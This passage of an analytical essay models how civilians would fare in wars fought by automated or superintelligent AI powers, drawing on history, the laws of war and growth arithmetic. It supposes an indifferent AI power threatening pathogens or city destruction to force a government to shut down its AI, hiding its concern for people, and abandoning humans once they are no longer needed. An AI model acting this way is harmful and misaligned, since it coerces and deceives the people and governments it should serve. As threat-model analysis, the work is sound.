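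The figure goes back to a novel, *One Second After*, in which an EMP attack kills 90% of Americans within a year. At the House hearing in July 2008, Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described an advance copy and asked Graham, who chaired the government's commission on EMP, whether this was realistic. Graham said it was "in the correct range". He offered no model, but reasoned that a mainly rural economy could probably support about 30 million people, a tenth of the population at the time.

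Others linked to the commission have given different numbers. Power Magazine reports that former CIA director James Woolsey told the Senate there were two estimates, the lower being two-thirds of the population, and that the commission's 2008 report dealt with the matter briefly. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* quotes commission member Lowell Wood, who gave the commission's estimate as "tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more". Tens of millions would be far below 90% of the population.

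Graham's comparison with the past is weak. The United States had about 30 million people in 1860, but 123 million in 1930, when only about one farm in ten had electricity. Americans in 1930 did have coal, railways and millions of horses, which Americans now could not replace quickly. But Americans now would still have better seeds and far more stored food than people did in 1860.

Corn gives a rough idea of how much food there would be. An adult could get enough calories from about 210 kilograms a year, although it would be a bad diet. For the whole country, that is

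340 million × 210 kg ≈ 71 million tonnes.

American farmers harvest nearly 400 million tonnes of corn a year, enough to feed the country for more than five years. A harvest 48% smaller would still feed it for almost three. Just before the harvest, when stocks are lowest, silos usually hold enough for about half a year. So if most Americans starved, the main reason would be that nobody could move the food from the Midwest to the cities.

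Water would be a more urgent problem. People can live for only a few days without it, and tens of millions of city residents would have to find water and boil it. No large modern country has lost its whole grid for months, so nobody can rule out a death toll in the tens of millions. But the measured death tolls are far below 90% of the population. Germany and Iraq each lost around 1% of their people or less. For nine in ten to die, the blackout would have to cover the whole country for a year, with almost no repairs, foreign help or evacuation to places with food.

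### Sharing a grid with data centres and robot factories

Armies have attacked electrical systems for decades, partly to slow weapons production and partly to put pressure on governments. An enemy would have a stronger reason to attack those of an automated power, because its decision-making, its factories and many of its weapons would depend on electricity. Cutting the supply would be like cutting off an army's food, fuel and commanders at once. The attacker might keep hitting the grid throughout the war, leaving engineers little time to repair it.

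The owner of the grid would also have to decide how to divide the remaining power after an attack. Suppose the grid produces 100 units, of which machines use 60 and people 40, and an attack destroys half of its output. Giving machines priority would use all 50 remaining units and leave people with none, while giving people priority would leave them their full 40 and the machines 10. Germany faced a similar choice between using nitrogen for fertilizer and using it for explosives, and it chose explosives.

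However, keeping people alive would take much less than 40 units. If water, sewage, hospitals and cold storage needed five, supplying them would use a tenth of the electricity left after the attack. If an industrial explosion then raised the machines' electricity use a hundredfold and an attack again destroyed half the supply, the same five units would be less than 0.2% of what remained. A superintelligent power that no longer needed human workers might still not repair the lines to their towns.

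Giving data centres their own power plants and grids would remove much of the danger, because an enemy could then disable the data centres without turning off a city's water. Hendrycks and colleagues want large data centres far from cities for a similar reason, though distance does not help if the data centres and cities still share power lines. A combatant that expected its enemy to spare civilians might deliberately keep its data centres on the same grid as its cities.

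### Preparing people to survive without the grid

Graham told Congress that the country could not afford to protect everything, but could design its infrastructure so that a failure did no lasting damage. Engineers could then restart it before people ran out of supplies. He thought this would cost little compared with the infrastructure itself. His plan suits a single attack better than a long war, in which the enemy could strike again after each repair.

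So people also need ways to live without the grid. Many Yemeni households bought solar panels after the public electricity supply collapsed, and even a small panel can charge a phone and run a light. Towns could keep hand pumps, water-treatment supplies and generators for clinics. These measures would matter most in the first weeks, because dirty water kills people long before food runs out.

Moersdorf and colleagues would use the first year to make tools and wagons, save seed and teach farmers older methods. Larger food stores would help, but filling them could raise prices for people who are already hungry. Farms that use fewer industrial inputs would lose less, though they may need more land or labour. One commentator in *Just how secure is the global food supply?* (Advanced Science News) rejects organic farming as the answer and notes that farmers respond to economic incentives. Unless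 a government paid them, few would accept lower profits every year to prepare for a war that may never come.

*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines how the United States could cope if all farming stopped but its industry survived. Large food reserves would give the country more time to scale up other sources of food, and its varied industry might keep running without foreign trade. The study leaves out the damage to infrastructure that it says a real war would probably cause.

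If a war destroyed the electrical grid, people could still farm by hand, and if a nuclear winter ruined the harvest, factories could still make some food. A war that did both could leave people without either source of food.

Advanced automation could make repairs much faster. Large transformers now take one to two years to build, but robots might build them in days and install them without waiting for human crews. A government that still controlled its AI could restore running water before most people were in danger. In territory held by an AI power that did not care about people, the same machines might repair only the lines to its own factories.

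## Whether populations would still be targets or hostages

Armies have often killed civilians on purpose, largely because those civilians built weapons, fed soldiers, hid guerrillas or lived on land the armies wanted. If machines took over the work and the fighting, there might be less to gain from attacking people or protecting them.

The idea that armies should spare civilians is fairly new. According to ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, December 8, 2023*, a post on a history blog, for most of history people assumed that enemy civilians were fair targets for killing or enslavement. In the oldest kind of warfare, civilians were often the main target, because the aim was to drive a rival group away.

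In *Targeting Civilians in War*, the political scientist Alexander Downes defines civilian victimization as a government-approved strategy that kills noncombatants on purpose or is bound to kill large numbers of them. He includes bombing, blockades, sieges and forced removals, but he counts people who build weapons as combatants.

*Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (Downes, 2006) tested two explanations for why governments attack civilians, using wars between states from 1816 to 2003, and found statistical support for both. The first is that a long war makes governments desperate to avoid defeat or save their own soldiers' lives. The second is that they want to annex land and see the people living there as a threat. *Civilized Barbarism* (MacDonald, 2023) uses Downes's data to calculate that 31% of states in these wars targeted civilians. The share was 6% in the nineteenth century and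 38% in the twentieth, though only 35 cases come from the nineteenth.

### Attacks on workers and morale

In the Second World War, Britain bombed German cities to break their residents' morale, especially that of industrial workers. Downes puts the deaths at 300,000 and regards them as the purpose of the campaign, not a side effect. The bombing was a very crude way to reduce war production. Downes cites an estimate that even in industrial cities, two-thirds of residents are civilians by his definition, so bombs that killed people there at random would kill about two civilians for each war worker.

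If robots did all the work, killing people would not reduce production. Before full automation, an attacker might want to kill the few people whose skills machines lacked. In June 2025, Israel killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists. A power racing to build superintelligence might attack its rival's best researchers in the same way, which would endanger their families and neighbours but not whole cities.

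Attacks on morale are meant to make a government give in. In *Bombing to Win*, Pape (1996) examined whether military pressure made governments accept an attacker's demands, and how much bombing contributed compared with armies and navies. He studied Japan, Germany, Korea, Vietnam and Iraq in detail, and later counted 40 cases from the First World War to the Gulf War of 1991.

Pape found that success came from denial, which means convincing the enemy that its military plans will fail. Punishing civilians and killing leaders did not work. Simon Mace's article *Bombing to Win*, named after Pape's book, quotes Pape's conclusion that no strategic bombing campaign has ever been decisive.

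Critics often found Pape's categories too mechanistic, according to War on the Rocks. Real campaigns do mix them. Japan surrendered in 1945 after a naval blockade, the burning of its cities, two atomic bombs and a Soviet attack, and historians still argue about which mattered most. A list of bombing campaigns is also likely to miss threats that worked before much bombing took place, as when the Dutch surrendered after Germany bombed Rotterdam and threatened to bomb Utrecht. So Pape has good evidence that bombing civilians for years rarely wins a war, but weaker evidence on whether a government would resist a credible threat to kill all its civilians at once.

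Governments may attack civilians even if doing so seldom works. Cochran (2010) notes that much recent research explains these attacks by the attackers' belief that they will help. A superintelligent power might judge more accurately whether an attack would help and skip those that would achieve nothing, but it would also be better at recognising the cases where attacking civilians would work.

In past wars, low morale could hurt a government by leading workers to stay at home, soldiers to desert, or voters to demand peace. With robots doing the work and the fighting, terrorising a population would help an attacker only if the enemy's leaders cared about their people or feared them.

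Robots would also weaken one cause of desperation. *Restraint or Propellant?* (Downes 2007) found that democracies kill more civilians in wars of attrition, where each side tries to wear the other down, than in other wars, and that in wars of attrition they kill about as many as autocracies do, perhaps more. One plausible reason is that voters punish leaders when soldiers die, so leaders look for ways to win that put fewer soldiers at risk. A government that lost only machines would feel less of this pressure, but it would still fear defeat.

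### Guerrillas and land

Guerrillas rely on local people for food, shelter and recruits. Mao Zedong compared guerrillas to fish and the people to the sea. Some governments have tried to defeat guerrillas by attacking or removing the people they rely on. *Political Violence Thought of the Week* (Political Violence at Glance, 2012) quotes the political scientist Benjamin Valentino's explanation that guerrillas can hide and fight back but the villagers who support them cannot, so some regimes have found it easier to attack the villagers. In *From the Colonial War Handbooks*, Alex de Waal quotes the French colonel Roger Trinquier's advice to remove everyone from guerrilla areas and leave the land "absolutely uninhabitable".

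*Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) compared 147 wars from 1945 to 2000 and found that mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars. Among guerrilla wars, it was much more likely where the guerrillas had strong local support or posed a major threat to the regime. The paper concludes that mass killing is often a calculated strategy. But part of the link may run from state violence to insurgency, since Cochran cites research showing that people join insurgencies to protect themselves from such violence.

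Indiscriminate violence against civilians can defeat guerrillas. In the Boer War of 1899–1902, British troops burned farms in southern Africa and moved Boer families into camps, where about 28,000 people died, most of them children. Downes studies this case in *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves*.

This motive would remain wherever humans were still fighting. If an AI power occupied a country, it might face a human resistance that needed food and hiding places, and it could attack the people who provided them. Machine guerrillas would not need villages, but if they charged from a town's electricity supply, their enemy would have a reason to cut it off.

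Better information could make such attacks less common. In *The Logic of Vulnerability and Civilian Victimization*, Costalli, Moro and Ruggeri studied Italy from 1943 to 1945, when the forces in control were fighting both the Allies and an insurgency. They argue that these forces attacked civilians more when the front line was moving, because they knew less about their surroundings and had less reliable supplies. A superintelligent power with cameras everywhere could pick out individual fighters. It might also be so strong that resistance never seriously threatened it. In that case the 147 wars would suggest a lower risk of mass killing, although none of them involved such an unequal fight.

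Of the motives for targeting civilians, the wish for land depends least on human labour. An attacker that plans to annex a territory may kill or expel its inhabitants because they could help the enemy now or rebel later. Conquerors have often let people stay because they needed them to farm the land and pay taxes. A power that wanted the land for solar panels and robot factories would not have that reason to let them stay, so automation could strengthen this motive.

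### Rulers who no longer need their people

Once machines did the work, an enemy would gain little by killing factory workers and, for the most part, little by killing civilians to damage morale. But whether people would be safer also depends on whether anyone would defend them.

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, gives a reason to doubt that anyone would. They start from the "resource curse", the tendency of some oil-rich states to neglect their citizens. A government that gets its money from oil does not need educated, productive taxpayers, so it has less reason to pay for schools or listen to voters. Drago and Laine argue that AI able to replace human labour would have a similar effect on governments and companies everywhere.

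Their argument is about the economy in general, but it applies to war. During the Boer War, Britain's army rejected many volunteers because of poor health. This alarmed the government, and in 1906 Parliament allowed local authorities to feed hungry schoolchildren. A state with a robot army would have no such reason to care whether children grew up strong, and less reason to build shelters for them.

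There are good objections. Rich countries spend huge sums on pensioners, who neither work nor fight. Norway has a lot of oil and treats its citizens very well. Drago and Laine attribute this to the strong democratic institutions Norway had before it found oil, which suggests institutions can outlast the economic need for people. The resource curse itself is also in dispute. A 2011 study by the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no sign that reliance on oil and minerals made them more authoritarian.

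But pensioners can vote, and most governments still need the support of people who work. Nobody has seen a government that needed no workers, taxpayers or soldiers. The analogy is therefore a reason to worry about rulers with no checks on their power, but it does not show that democracies would abandon their people.

Rulers have also needed people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow gave up partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. A ruler with robot soldiers would not face that kind of refusal. But the need for human cooperation may never have been a very strong safeguard. Kalyvas (2016), discussing a book by Valentino, notes that mass political violence needs very little public support and that very small groups tend to carry it out.

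Seunghoon Chae, in *Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts*, argues that military strength can either protect civilians or endanger them. Weak armies have desperate soldiers who are hard to control, and they are bad at telling opponents from everyone else. A strong army can avoid these problems, but it can also kill civilians more efficiently if its government wants them dead. An obedient robot army would be far better both at avoiding these problems and at killing civilians on its government's orders.

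Automation could therefore make attacks on people rarer and still raise the number of deaths. Suppose a town in a war between human armies has a 30% chance of being attacked and would lose a tenth of its people if attacked, for an expected loss of 3%. If automation cut the chance to 10%, but an attack would kill half the people because nobody defended or helped the town, the expected loss would be 5%.

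### Populations as hostages

Nuclear deterrence gives an enemy a reason to threaten people regardless of the work they do. Schelling compared the balance of terror to the ancient practice of exchanging hostages. A king might send his son to live at a rival's court, where the boy would be killed if the king broke the peace. With nuclear missiles, nobody has to be sent, because each side can kill the other's people at home.

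In the 1960s, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought the United States should be able to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry, even after a Soviet first strike. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences, which left both populations exposed to a counterattack.

How well such a threat works depends on how much safer the hostages would be if their government gave in. Let r be the chance that the people die if their government resists, y the chance that they die if it gives in, H the value it places on their lives, and C what it would lose by giving in. It should give in when

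(r − y)H > C.

Suppose an enemy threatens a city of ten million, and each resident has a 60% chance of being killed if the government refuses its demands and a 10% chance if the government gives in. Giving in saves five million lives on average. If the government thinks the enemy will probably kill everyone after winning, and puts the chance of death after giving in at 55%, giving in saves only half a million.

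Retired people and babies make as good hostages as factory workers, so none of this depends on labour. It depends on whether a combatant values people or needs them, which gives four cases to consider.

### Both combatants value people

Two governments at war could rely on the Cold War arrangement, which gives both sides a strong reason to leave cities alone.

Deterrence can fail even when both sides have populations to lose. Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities in 1940, when neither could kill most of the other's people quickly and each believed that its own people could endure the bombing. Deterrence was stronger in the Cold War because a nuclear attack would have been much worse and nobody could have stopped it.

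Automated industry could bring back the conditions of 1940 by allowing a government to build enough interceptors and shelters to protect its own people. That government would then have little to lose by attacking the enemy's people.

Deterrence also depends on leaders caring what happens to their people, or at least fearing their anger. In 1957, Mao told a meeting of communist leaders in Moscow that if half of humanity died in a nuclear war, the other half would remain and the world would become socialist. He may have been bluffing, since a leader who seems not to care about his people is harder to threaten. If Drago and Laine are right, automation could produce leaders who really don't care, and they would be hard to deter as well as hard to blackmail.

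### Only one combatant values people

In a war between a government and an AI power that is indifferent to human lives, the AI could exploit the government's concern for its people. It could threaten to release a pathogen or destroy a city unless the government shut down its own AI systems. Threatening people in return would not work, so the government would have to threaten something the AI values, such as its hardware or its last backup.

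The more the government cares about the people under threat, the more it might concede. If the government cares about people everywhere, the AI can also threaten neutral countries or the people already living under its control. A government might try to prevent such threats by announcing in advance that it would never give in, but the AI might then destroy a city to test whether the government meant it.

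An AI power using such threats would have good reason to keep most of its hostages alive, since killing them all would leave it with nothing to bargain with. That protection would end once the government had surrendered or collapsed, because threatening its people would no longer influence anyone and an indifferent AI would have no further use for them. A government that foresaw this would think surrender was nearly as dangerous for its people as resistance, and might fight on.

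An AI that cared only slightly about people could be threatened in the same way, but it would concede very little to protect them. It might also hide its concern so that its rivals never thought of using people against it.

### One combatant needs their labour

Early in an industrial explosion, an AI power might still need human miners and mechanics without caring about them. It would protect them as it protected its machines, and its enemy would have the same reason to bomb them as in past wars, which is to reduce war production.

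In past wars, being needed by their captors seems to have protected people, but not very much. Germany captured more than three million Soviet soldiers in 1941, and about two million of them died by early 1942, mostly from hunger, disease and shootings. The death rate then fell, partly because German leaders had decided they needed the prisoners as workers. More than a million others still died before the war ended.

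People can also be taken hostage to force others to work. In the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ruled as his private property from 1885 to 1908, armed agents locked up women until the men of their village brought in enough rubber. The agents' only interest in the villagers was the men's labour, and many of the women starved.

An AI power would need human labour only until robots were cheaper and more numerous, which might take just a few years if the number of robots doubled every year. Even during that time, people who could not work would have no protection.

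### Neither combatant values or needs people

If two AI powers neither cared about people nor needed them, neither could gain anything by threatening the other's population. Attacking people would not break the enemy's morale or deprive its factories of workers it needed. People would matter only if they were in the way, for example by using land or electricity that one of the powers wanted.

People who were neither targets nor hostages could be safer than hostages. Those in a fishing village far from any mine, port or data centre might see nothing of the war except lights in the sky, though nobody would take care to avoid hitting their village.

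Indifference can be deadly, as it was in the British camps of the Boer War. According to the historian Thomas Pakenham, whom Downes quotes, the British commander Lord Kitchener did not want the women and children in the camps to die but "was simply not interested." Conditions improved after the campaigner Emily Hobhouse reported on the camps and caused an outcry in Britain, but two AI powers would have no public at home to be outraged.

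### The Scramble for Africa as a test

Between about 1880 and 1914, European states expanded their control from roughly a tenth of Africa to nine-tenths. At a conference in Berlin in 1884–85, they agreed on rules for claiming territory, with no African ruler present. This is the best-known example of several much stronger powers competing for land whose inhabitants they hardly valued.

The powers rarely fought each other over it. When French and British troops met at Fashoda on the upper Nile in 1898, France backed down. Their wars were mostly against Africans, and such wars were unusually hard on civilians. MacDonald collected 193 cases of states fighting colonial wars from 1816 to 2003, in Africa and elsewhere:

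| | Colonial wars | Wars between states |
|---|---|---|
| States that targeted civilians | 76% | 31% |
| States that committed mass killing | 12.4% | 5.7% |

Mass killing here means the intentional killing of at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years. Troops burned villages in 72% of the colonial cases and destroyed food in 45%. An earlier study by Downes found that only 29% of colonial powers targeted civilians. MacDonald thinks his figure is higher because he had more cases and newer histories, which have uncovered abuses in wars once seen as restrained. He also cites an estimate that wars of colonial expansion killed 25 to 30 million people, 95% of them civilians. Records of these wars are poor, so that total is very uncertain.

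Most Africans nevertheless survived, but Europeans wanted them as workers, taxpayers and customers, and two fully automated powers would not have those reasons to keep people alive. In 1904, General Lothar von Trotha ordered the extermination of the Herero people in German South West Africa, now Namibia. The colony's governor, Theodor Leutwein, had argued against destroying them because the colony needed them as cattle herders and labourers. Berlin withdrew the order after about two months, when most of the Herero were already dead or dying, and put the survivors to forced labour.

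When the colonial powers fought each other in Africa, Africans suffered badly even though both sides needed them. In East Africa during the First World War, Britain used about a million African porters, and roughly 100,000 of them died. Both armies took food from villages, and famine followed.

Tasmania is a closer parallel to a war in which people are only obstacles. British settlers arrived in 1803 and wanted the land for sheep. Convicts sent from Britain did much of the work, so the settlers had little use for the several thousand Aboriginal people who lived there. By the mid-1830s, violence and disease had reduced them to a few hundred at most, and the colonial government had moved nearly all the survivors to a smaller island. Their descendants still live in Tasmania. The case suggests that the African example understates the danger people would face once their labour has no value.

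The colonial comparison could also be too pessimistic. MacDonald found that colonial powers were more likely to target civilians when they saw their enemies as a different race. These powers often used violence to punish whole communities and frighten them into obedience. An AI power that wanted nothing from people would have no reason to do this. Settlers also wanted the pastures and rivers that the inhabitants lived on, whereas machines could use deserts, the open sea or space.

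In other ways, the gap between the sides was much smaller in Africa than it would be with superintelligence. Ethiopia defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896 and stayed independent for another forty years. Europeans also needed the same air, water and crops as Africans, so they could not ruin the continent's climate without harming themselves. And some people in Europe and America campaigned against the atrocities in the Congo, which helped force Leopold to hand the territory over to the Belgian state in 1908.

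## Whether combatants would pay the cost of sparing bystanders

Christiano and Greenblatt both guess that protecting people would delay an AI's industrial growth by about a month or less. That delay would hardly matter to an AI that had already won, but it could be a much bigger disadvantage during a war, because the enemy's industry would keep growing.

### What a month's delay would do

Suppose two powers start with equal industries that double at the same rate, and one of them loses a month by protecting people. Its rival will then be larger by a factor of

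2^(d/T),

where *d* is the delay and *T* is the doubling time. If industry doubles every year, the rival is about 6% larger. If it doubles every week, the delay amounts to more than four doublings, and the rival is about 20 times larger.

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed in 1914 that a force's fighting strength rises with the square of its size, because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more targets. The table applies this rule, known as Lanchester's square law, to two forces with equally good weapons. The last column gives the share of the rival's force that would remain if the two fought until the smaller one was destroyed.

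| Doubling time | Rival's size | Rival's fighting strength | Rival's force left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.06 times | 1.12 times | 33% |
| 1 month | 2 times | 4 times | 87% |
| 2 weeks | 4.5 times | 20 times | 98% |
| 1 week | 20 times | about 400 times | 99.9% |

With a one-year doubling time, the rival would win but lose two-thirds of its machines. Slightly better weapons or a good defensive position could make up for a gap that small, so a combatant that cared about people might accept the delay. With a one-week doubling time, the rival would lose about one machine in a thousand, and only a combatant that valued people more than victory would accept it.

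The square law is a rough guide. It assumes that every machine can fire at every enemy machine, and it fits American losses on Iwo Jima in 1945 much better than the daily records of the Battle of Kursk. Its inaccuracy hardly matters in the fastest-growth scenario, because a force 20 times larger would probably win under any rule.

The month is a weaker assumption. It is only a guess, and it may shrink as growth speeds up, because a power whose factories doubled every week could build shelters quickly. For that power, losing a month of growth would mean losing more than four doublings, or 95% of the industry it could otherwise have had, which seems far too much to give up for shelters. If protecting people always set a power back by a twelfth of a doubling, its rival would be only 6% larger, however fast they grew. But protection could slow growth permanently. If a rival doubled every year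 and the protecting power's growth rate was 5% lower, the rival would be about 41% larger after ten years.

In the model, both industries also grow undisturbed. In a real war, each side would destroy some of the other's factories. If both ran into the same limit, such as a shortage of energy, the slower one would catch up a month later. Size would matter less if each side could still ruin the other after a surprise attack. The one-week doubling time is much more speculative than the one-year figure.

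### The price of three kinds of sparing

How much a combatant gives up to spare bystanders depends on what it tries to save. Redwood Research ranks three options from the largest sacrifice to the smallest: keeping the Earth livable, keeping people alive in shelters, and keeping only their minds, as software.

To keep the Earth livable, a combatant would have to limit its industry during the war, because waste heat alone would make large parts of the planet too hot for people once energy use had grown about a thousandfold. If one power stopped at a hundred times today's energy use and its enemy went on to a thousand, it would face an enemy ten times its size. Its restraint would also fail to keep the Earth livable, because the enemy's heat would warm the whole planet.

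Shelters can save people even if only one side builds them. Suppose each person needs 10 kilowatts for indoor food, clean air and cooling. Eight billion people would then need 80 terawatts, four times humanity's present energy use. A power that had only just automated its industry could shelter a small minority. Once energy use had grown to a thousand times today's level, sheltering everyone would take 0.4% of it. The 10 kilowatts is an assumption, but these figures suggest that a power that would abandon people in an early war might save them in a later one.

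Copying everyone's mind into a computer might take about a trillionth of an AI's resources, or less. But nobody knows how to do it, and it could be slow. Images of one cubic millimetre of human brain filled 1.4 million gigabytes, and a whole brain is more than a million times larger. A combatant with little time might find it easier to build shelters.

People also disagree about whether a copied mind would be a survivor. Those who think a person consists of memories and habits of thought may believe that the person lives on in the computer, while those who think a person is a living body will believe that the person died and left a good copy. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 27% leaned towards survival and 54% towards death. Greenblatt leaves the question to the people concerned, and accepts a copy as survival even without prior consent if the person would be fine with it on reflection.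 If a combatant copied everyone and let their bodies die, estimates of the death toll could range from zero to eight billion.

### Guarding people

A combatant would also have to stop the people it spared from helping its enemy or building an AI of their own. After the war, putting a few robot guards around each person and controls in every computer should take few of its resources. If each person and their guards used 20 kilowatts, all of humanity would need about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ watts. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so an AI that captured all of it would use less than half a trillionth of that power on people and their guards.

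One objection is that guards might have to succeed for billions of years, during which somebody could work out how to build an AI and find a hidden place to run it.

Guarding bystanders would be a much greater burden for a power in the early years of its industrial growth. Ten guards for each person would require 80 billion robots, about five million times the number of humanoid robots made in 2025. Each guard would be one machine fewer at the front, and the enemy might be trying to arm the people it guarded.

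### Sharing the cost

A delay puts a combatant at a disadvantage only if its rival doesn't share it. If the two sides' delays are *d₁* and *d₂*, the second side's advantage is

2^((d₁ − d₂)/T),

which equals 1 when the delays are the same, however fast industry grows. Two powers that each lost a month would be as evenly matched as before. The cost of sparing people would fall back to its tiny peacetime level, and even a power with no concern for people might agree to pay it in return for a small concession.

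Every strong power would have to join, because one that stayed out would gain on all the others. The delays would also have to be equal, which may require different rules for each side. If one power holds two billion people and the other 200 million, a rule that each must shelter everyone in its own territory puts about ten times the burden on the first. Posner explains in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy* that a state may break a rule that puts it at a disadvantage, and can't expect its enemy to act differently. The second power could take in some of the first's people to even out the burden, but they would then be in enemy hands.

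### When states keep the laws of war

Governments have long tried to share the burden of restraint through treaties on prisoners, civilians and poison gas. The political scientist James Morrow studied when they keep these promises. In *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), he points out that states already at war have no higher authority to enforce their treaties, so the rules work only if each side expects the other to follow them and finds it worthwhile to do the same.

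The law professor Chilton, in *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's later book, describes the data. They cover wars between states from 1899 to 1991. For each pair of enemies, Morrow graded how well each side followed the rules on several issues, using four levels from full compliance to none. He found that:

- Violations by one side tend to bring violations by the other. This link is 28% to 162% stronger when both have ratified the relevant treaty.
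- On issues that commanders control closely, such as gas and truces, both sides complied fully in 57% of cases where both had ratified and 37% where neither had.
- States rarely hold back while an enemy commits frequent, major violations. Leaving aside states that had little means of retaliating, Morrow found only seven cases, all about the treatment of the wounded.
- More intense wars have worse records.

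A combatant that kept protecting people while its enemy did not would therefore be very unusual. An agreement would have a better chance of protecting bystanders. However, Morrow's figures don't prove that treaties cause restraint, since states may ratify the rules they already expect to follow. Morrow also had to fill some gaps in the records with standard grades.

States kept the rules on chemical and biological weapons best and the rules on civilians worst. Morrow argues that this is because soldiers can't use gas unless their commanders supply it, while any soldier with a rifle can shoot a civilian. When soldiers break the rules on their own, the enemy can't tell whether their government intended it, and retaliation can spread. Robots under a single command would remove much of this confusion, so AI powers might keep an agreement about civilians as reliably as states have kept the ban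 on gas.

Morrow's other explanation, that civilians often can't hit back, is more worrying for bystanders. Their own side can retaliate against the enemy's civilians, but retaliation against an AI power indifferent to people would have to target something else, such as data centres. Morrow argues that the laws of war help contain violence by keeping retaliation within the same issue, so that mistreating prisoners does not lead to bombing cities. An agreement with an indifferent AI would lack that protection.

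It is also unclear who would hold an AI power to its word. Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* finds that ratifying a treaty makes democracies more likely to comply with it but does not affect other states' compliance. This may be because voters and courts can punish leaders who break the treaty. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* argues that states also spare civilians when they expect pressure from democracies outside the war. A war between the world's strongest powers might leave no outsider strong enough to apply that pressure.

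### What happened to prisoners

In the Second World War, about 4% of Western prisoners in German camps died, compared with 57% of Soviet prisoners, according to figures Chilton takes from Morrow's book. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the treaties on prisoners, and each side held soldiers the other wanted back. The Soviet Union had not ratified the treaties.

Britain and Germany retaliated against each other's prisoners, but within limits. In October 1942, Germany handcuffed more than a thousand prisoners after finding British orders to tie up captured Germans. Britain and Canada responded by handcuffing German prisoners. Both sides had stopped by the end of 1943.

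The missing treaty can't fully explain the Soviet deaths. In July 1941, the Soviet government offered to follow an older set of rules if Germany did the same, and Germany ignored the offer. German leaders planned to starve millions of people in the east and saw many Soviet prisoners as racially inferior. Reciprocity could do little for those prisoners because German leaders did not want them to live and cared too little about captured German soldiers to bargain for them.

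### Safe zones that held and safe zones that failed

Enemies can also agree to leave particular places alone. Gillard (2024) reviews such arrangements in *Enhancing the security of civilians in conflict*, written for the British think tank Chatham House, and stresses that they need good faith from both sides.

Some of the zones that held were small, and both sides had agreed to them. In the Falklands War of 1982, Britain and Argentina set aside a patch of sea about 20 nautical miles across for seven hospital ships, which treated hundreds of wounded. In 1991, Croatia and Yugoslavia agreed to protect an area around the hospital in Osijek. According to Chatham House, the Red Cross supervised the zone, and only certain people could enter, such as patients, staff, the elderly and young children.

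Larger zones have sometimes worked too. In Shanghai, a zone that the French priest Robert Jacquinot set up in November 1937 sheltered more than 300,000 refugees until 1940, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *New book sheds light on forgotten WWII hero* (2025). But in Hankow, Time's *War in China Safety Zones* reports, the Japanese navy promised to respect his zone and the army then took over its buildings to house troops. In northern Iraq in 1991, American-led troops and aircraft protected the Kurds who had fled the government's attacks, although it was unclear whether the government had consented to the zone.

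Sri Lanka's government declared three "no-fire zones" in early 2009 without the agreement of the Tamil rebels it was fighting. The rebels did nothing to keep armed men out of them, and government forces attacked the zones constantly in the last weeks of the war, killing large numbers of civilians.

The most notorious failure was Srebrenica, a town in Bosnia that the UN Security Council declared a safe area in April 1993. Bosnian government forces there agreed to give up their weapons, but the agreement did not define the area it covered. They handed over about 300 weapons, many broken, and moved others out of town. UN officials told their troops not to search too hard, then announced that the disarmament had succeeded. The Bosnian Serb forces around the town never withdrew their heavy weapons.

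In July 1995, about 2,000 Serb soldiers with tanks and artillery attacked Srebrenica. The Dutch peacekeepers there had 150 lightly armed fighting men, and their superiors did not send enough air support to stop the attack. The Serbs captured the town and killed about 8,000 men and boys.

Chatham House partly blames military operations launched from inside Bosnia's safe areas for the attacks on those areas. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to General Assembly resolution 53/35* (1999) found no credible evidence that such operations had provoked the attack on Srebrenica. The largest raid from the town killed at most four Serbs, and many of the raids were for food. The Serbs wanted the land and attacked to remove the people on it.

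The United Nations concluded that a safe area must either be demilitarised with both sides' agreement or have a force strong enough to defend it. Srebrenica met neither condition, and partly disarming it only made it easier to capture. Agreement is often impossible to get. Russia's opposition made a proposed demilitarised zone around the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine highly unlikely, according to the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium*.

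An AI power could defend a safe zone well, but it would have to take machines away from the rest of the war. The zone would be safer on land that no combatant wanted. Safe zones might also put everyone outside them in more danger. Before the Security Council created safe areas in Bosnia, officials warned it that declaring some areas safe would imply that the others were not (United Nations, 1999).

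### Cheating, inspections and human shields

An agreement to share delays would fail if one side could secretly skip its own. The faster industry grows, the sooner the other side has to detect cheating. If industry doubles every year, a side that cheats undetected for a month gains about 6% more industry. If it doubles every week, the other side would have to catch the cheater within 14 hours to keep the gain that small.

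Past inspectors have been much slower than that. In 2018, scientists reported that somebody had apparently been making CFC-11, a gas banned by treaty, since about 2013. They traced much of it to eastern China only in 2019. An industry that doubled every year would have grown 64-fold in those six years. AI powers would have better sensors, but their enemies would also be better at hiding things.

Shelters would be easier to check than emissions, because inspectors could visit them and count the people. Copied minds would be harder to check, because an inspector might struggle to tell whether the data on a computer held a million people or a convincing fake.

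But if a combatant tells its enemy where bystanders are, the enemy can use that information to choose targets. Gillard reports that some medical charities in Syria refused to share the locations of their facilities for this reason. In Yemen, aid agencies listed more than 28,000 sites, probably more than any army could take into account. A superintelligent power could easily keep track of them all, but it could still misuse the list. In 2022, the Saudi-led coalition tried to justify bombing a detention centre in Yemen by claiming that nobody had put it on the list.

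Protected sites can also become military ones. Gillard gives the example of an armed group taking over a warehouse to store weapons. If the aid agency removes the warehouse from the list of protected sites, it tips off the enemy, but if the agency leaves it on, the list becomes less reliable. Some agencies avoid this problem by updating the whole list at regular intervals without giving reasons.

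A combatant might do the same thing on purpose by building data centres under shelters. If it put half of its data centres there, an enemy that kept the agreement could attack only the other half. The enemy would soon have a strong reason to break the agreement, and the people in the shelters would lose their protection if it did.

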